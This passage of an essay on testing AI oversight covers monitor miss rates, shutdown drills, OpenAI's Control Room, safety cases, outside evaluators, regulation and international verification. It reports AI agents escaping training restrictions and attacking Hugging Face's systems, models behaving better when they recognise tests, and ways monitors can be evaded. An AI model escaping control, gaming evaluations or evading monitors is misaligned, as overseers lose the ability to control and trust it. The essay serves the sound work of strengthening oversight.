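The bound also doesn't cover errors unlike the planted ones. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones. A tester who plants only obvious errors will measure a miss rate of about 1%. If half of the real errors are subtle, the real rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%. Airports have had this problem. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Testing screeners with images of weapons in bags measures how well they read X-rays, but not whether they would find something taped to an attacker's back.

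Even realistic planted errors give a false result if they can be recognised as a test. A reviewer who suspects a test may read more carefully than usual, and evaluation awareness can lead an AI system to behave better during one. An agent trying to get past a monitor will also look for its weak points, and a fixed set of planted errors doesn't reproduce that search. Testers can get closer to it by having a capable model play the attacker. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research asked GPT-4 to write programs with hidden flaws, and tested whether a weaker model and a small number of human checks could stop those flaws from getting through. Such a test gives some assurance about attackers no more capable than the one in the experiment, but the next model may be more capable.

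### Timing a shutdown

The time it takes to stop a system is easier to measure than the share of problems that monitoring misses, but measuring it requires stopping a system. OpenAI had an unplanned test in September 2026, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

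That was fast, but OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically and it didn't. Staff were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Nearly nine-tenths of the time it took to stop the run came after a person had started investigating.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that number still has permission. Once someone withdraws the permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software stores Control Room's recent answers and reuses them instead of sending a new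 request every time. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

This is a sensible design because the shutdown doesn't depend on a job that may be faulty or tampered with. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order to stop. In September, staff would still have taken 18 minutes to get to the alert, plus the time they needed to resolve their confusion. OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job.

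In a useful drill, the tester plants an incident without telling the staff on duty. The tester records when they notice it, understand it, decide what to do and intervene, and then checks that nothing is still running. OpenAI overlooked one version of its model when it shut down the others in July. It now continually looks for models running outside Control Room, its system for stopping them, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

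The slowest shutdown drill matters more than the average. If 19 drills take five minutes and one, on a Sunday night, takes three hours, the average is about 14 minutes, which is not close to the time any drill took. Even if all 20 drills succeed, up to 14% of shutdowns could still fail, by the same calculation as before.

Testing a monitor on the records of an old incident takes fewer resources. In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, its new monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, Business Today reports. But a replay can't show how agents would react to the new monitoring, because their actions are already recorded.

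### Who should run each test

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers, which need different information and can make different changes. The last column of the table assigns tests to these layers, on the principle that nobody should set the only test of their own work.

| Layer | What its overseers do | Example in a hospital | Tests they should run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct or halt single outputs before they do harm | A radiologist corrects an AI-written report | Routine checks that alerts arrive and the stop control works |
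| Systemic | Watch for patterns over many cases, then retrain or redesign the system | A designer notices that the tool is becoming less accurate | Planted errors and unannounced drills for the real-time staff |
| Compliance | Enforce laws and contracts | A compliance officer orders retraining after reading patient reports | A secret set of planted errors, and checks that the systemic staff fixed earlier failures |

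Systemic staff are well placed to measure the miss rate because they see many cases and can change the system afterwards. But they also have a reason to choose test errors that their own design handles well, so the compliance staff or an outside inspector should keep some test errors that the designers have never seen.

Someone also has to test the connections between layers, which failed at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. A drill could give the people on duty a problem they can't resolve and check whether it reaches someone who can. Gaube and colleagues found a similar weakness by documenting the oversight of a hiring system. The system had two official overseers, and each might have left the job to the other.

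### How a safety case works

Deciding whether a system is safe enough to use takes an argument as well as test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Britain, for example, began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to show that the platform is safe, so inspectors don't have to prove that it is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about both developing and releasing AI models.

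*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that an AI system is safe. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one. The developer could also rely on the judgement of a credible AI adviser. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve, and the last still requires people to establish that the adviser is credible.

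A simplified safety case for a training run might claim that the run won't seriously harm anyone outside the company, and support this with four smaller claims:

1. The agents can't reach the internet. Evidence: strong models have tried to escape and failed.
2. If an agent does escape, the monitor will raise an alert within 30 minutes. Evidence: planted escapes.
3. Staff will stop the run within 10 minutes of an alert. Evidence: unannounced drills.
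4. An escaped agent can't do serious harm in 40 minutes. Evidence: the speed of earlier attacks.

The argument still holds if the first claim is false, as long as the other three are true. A critic would probably start with the fourth. The agents in July took almost 13 hours to gain wide control of Hugging Face's systems, but a better model might need much less time. The critic could also ask whether the testers used this model or an older one, and how many planted escapes there were. The most damaging objection may be one that isn't on the list, for instance that the company might use a misaligned model's output to train its next model, which would cause harm without any escape.

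A safety case provides little assurance unless someone tries to find flaws in it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had treated the work as paperwork.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to anticipate.

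Some of OpenAI's guidelines respond to what went wrong in 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the run is blocked. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, with any one of them able to veto the run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. This rule alone wouldn't have stopped the September run, because a person did acknowledge the alert.

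In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would count an attempted escape as an incident even if the barrier held, and would give a veto to the board and to technical staff. Counting attempts seems right, because a company that records only successful escapes learns nothing from the failed ones, which are usually more common.

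OpenAI has already put part of this into practice. According to Raj, by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and every veto they describe belongs to an OpenAI executive, whose own company would be hurt by the delay.

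In a proposal reported on 1 December, OpenAI suggested common standards that would require every company to show it has adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. It wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels.

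### Outside evaluators

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set out four conditions for a good outside evaluator: expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. The list omits a fifth condition, the power to stop something.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outside evaluators the most access. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.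 Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it inside the company, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case depends on claims like these, so Apollo could do much of the work of a hostile critic.

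Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. This criticism seems fair because assessors receive only what OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs.

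In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on confidential information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, employees who worry about losing their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

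Evaluators' independence is weaker than their access at both companies, because each company chooses its own evaluators. The clearest conflict of interest involves Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly for evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with.

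Independent checking requires enough reviewers as well as skilled ones. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents at work in August, or about 5,000 for each of the six METR employees. Six people can still examine the oversight system itself, for example by planting errors in it, which takes far less reading than reviewing all the agents' work.

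The comparison with banks also fails because METR has no power to enforce its findings. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas Anthropic can carry on even if METR publishes a worrying report.

### What the law adds

If the law requires an audit, a company can't cancel it when it expects bad news. The laws and proposals differ considerably in what they require and who enforces them.

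The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

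The Commission still has to learn about a problem in time to act on it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act gives regulators tools for occasional checks, which are poorly suited to agents, and that governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise. Enforcement is also split between the EU's AI Office, which is responsible for general-purpose models, and national authorities, which are responsible for many of the systems built on them, so an agent may fall under both. The Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the market, so it's less clear what the Commission could have done about the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

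California's transparency law for frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require an outside audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, covers released models and, in some cases, the risk that models used inside the company will get around oversight.

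Two California bills from 2025 were meant to create a market for AI audits. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers would have had a reason to volunteer, because certification gave them some protection against lawsuits over harm, but private certifiers that compete for customers may also compete to be lenient. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would have given auditors the power to halt a training run. Illinois went further and passed a law that requires companies to have audits. Such a law still does little if the company can pick a friendly auditor or control what the auditor sees.

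The White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary, and the companies decide how much the auditor sees.

| Check | Binding on the company? | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Yes | In force since 2 August |
| California's transparency law | Yes | In force since January, without compulsory audits |
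| Illinois's audit law | Yes | Passed |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, as bills | Introduced in 2025 |
| White House accord | No | Signed on 29 September |
| METR at Anthropic | By agreement | In use since October |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | By agreement | Signed on 16 November |
| OpenAI's safety cases and Control Room | Company's own rules | In use, on OpenAI's account |
| Joint standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | No | Promised for early 2027 |

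A company can end most of the checks that involve the closest access to its models. The Commission, by contrast, can order a company to act but has no staff working alongside the engineers.

### Checking another country's AI

No regulator can send inspectors into a foreign country without its consent. If two governments agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know whether the other was complying. The closest precedent is the nuclear safeguards system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors seal containers, install cameras and count the nuclear material that a state has declared. They aim to notice within about a month if someone diverts 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

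Large AI training runs also leave physical traces. Suppose a run uses 100,000 advanced chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment. The run would draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellites can spot the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government could also compare the number sold with the number it finds in known data centres.

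These methods show how much computing a country could do, but not what that computing is used for. A data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on, and that the developer keep a log of the training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the run to check that the records matched the log.

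As with planted errors, inspectors can rely on a random sample. If 1% of the chips in a data centre are doing forbidden work and still hold the evidence, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Because inspectors don't need to read every chip's records, a government worried about its companies' secrets should find this kind of inspection easier to accept. But it only works if the chips keep reliable records, and a state that controls the building may be able to tamper with them.

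Random sampling also works only on chips that inspectors know about. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq in the 1980s, when its inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, many states agreed to let inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, since even tiny particles can reveal that someone has enriched uranium there.

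Software leaves no particles for inspectors to detect, and copying a finished model uses up nothing they could count. A state could also hide a training run by dividing it among many sites. If it used 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, each site would draw 1.4 megawatts, less than many factories. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which would slow the training but probably not prevent it. Smugglers have already got advanced chips past American export controls, so counts based on sales would miss some chips.

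AI training runs become easier to hide every year as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 12,500 in two years. Uranium enrichment hasn't become easier nearly as fast. A treaty could lower its computing limit to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, including ones that do ordinary work.

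International verification could make a very large secret training run difficult for now. It would be much less useful for overseeing how existing models are used. Even the IAEA can't stop a violation. It reports to its member states and the UN Security Council, which have to decide what to do.

The United States and China are still far from an arrangement of this kind. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios and Reuters reported that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Washington also announced a channel for AI incidents. The American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

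The incident channel resembles the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call could keep the Chinese government from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack. This requires no inspectors, but the company must notice what its agents have done and tell its own government. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.
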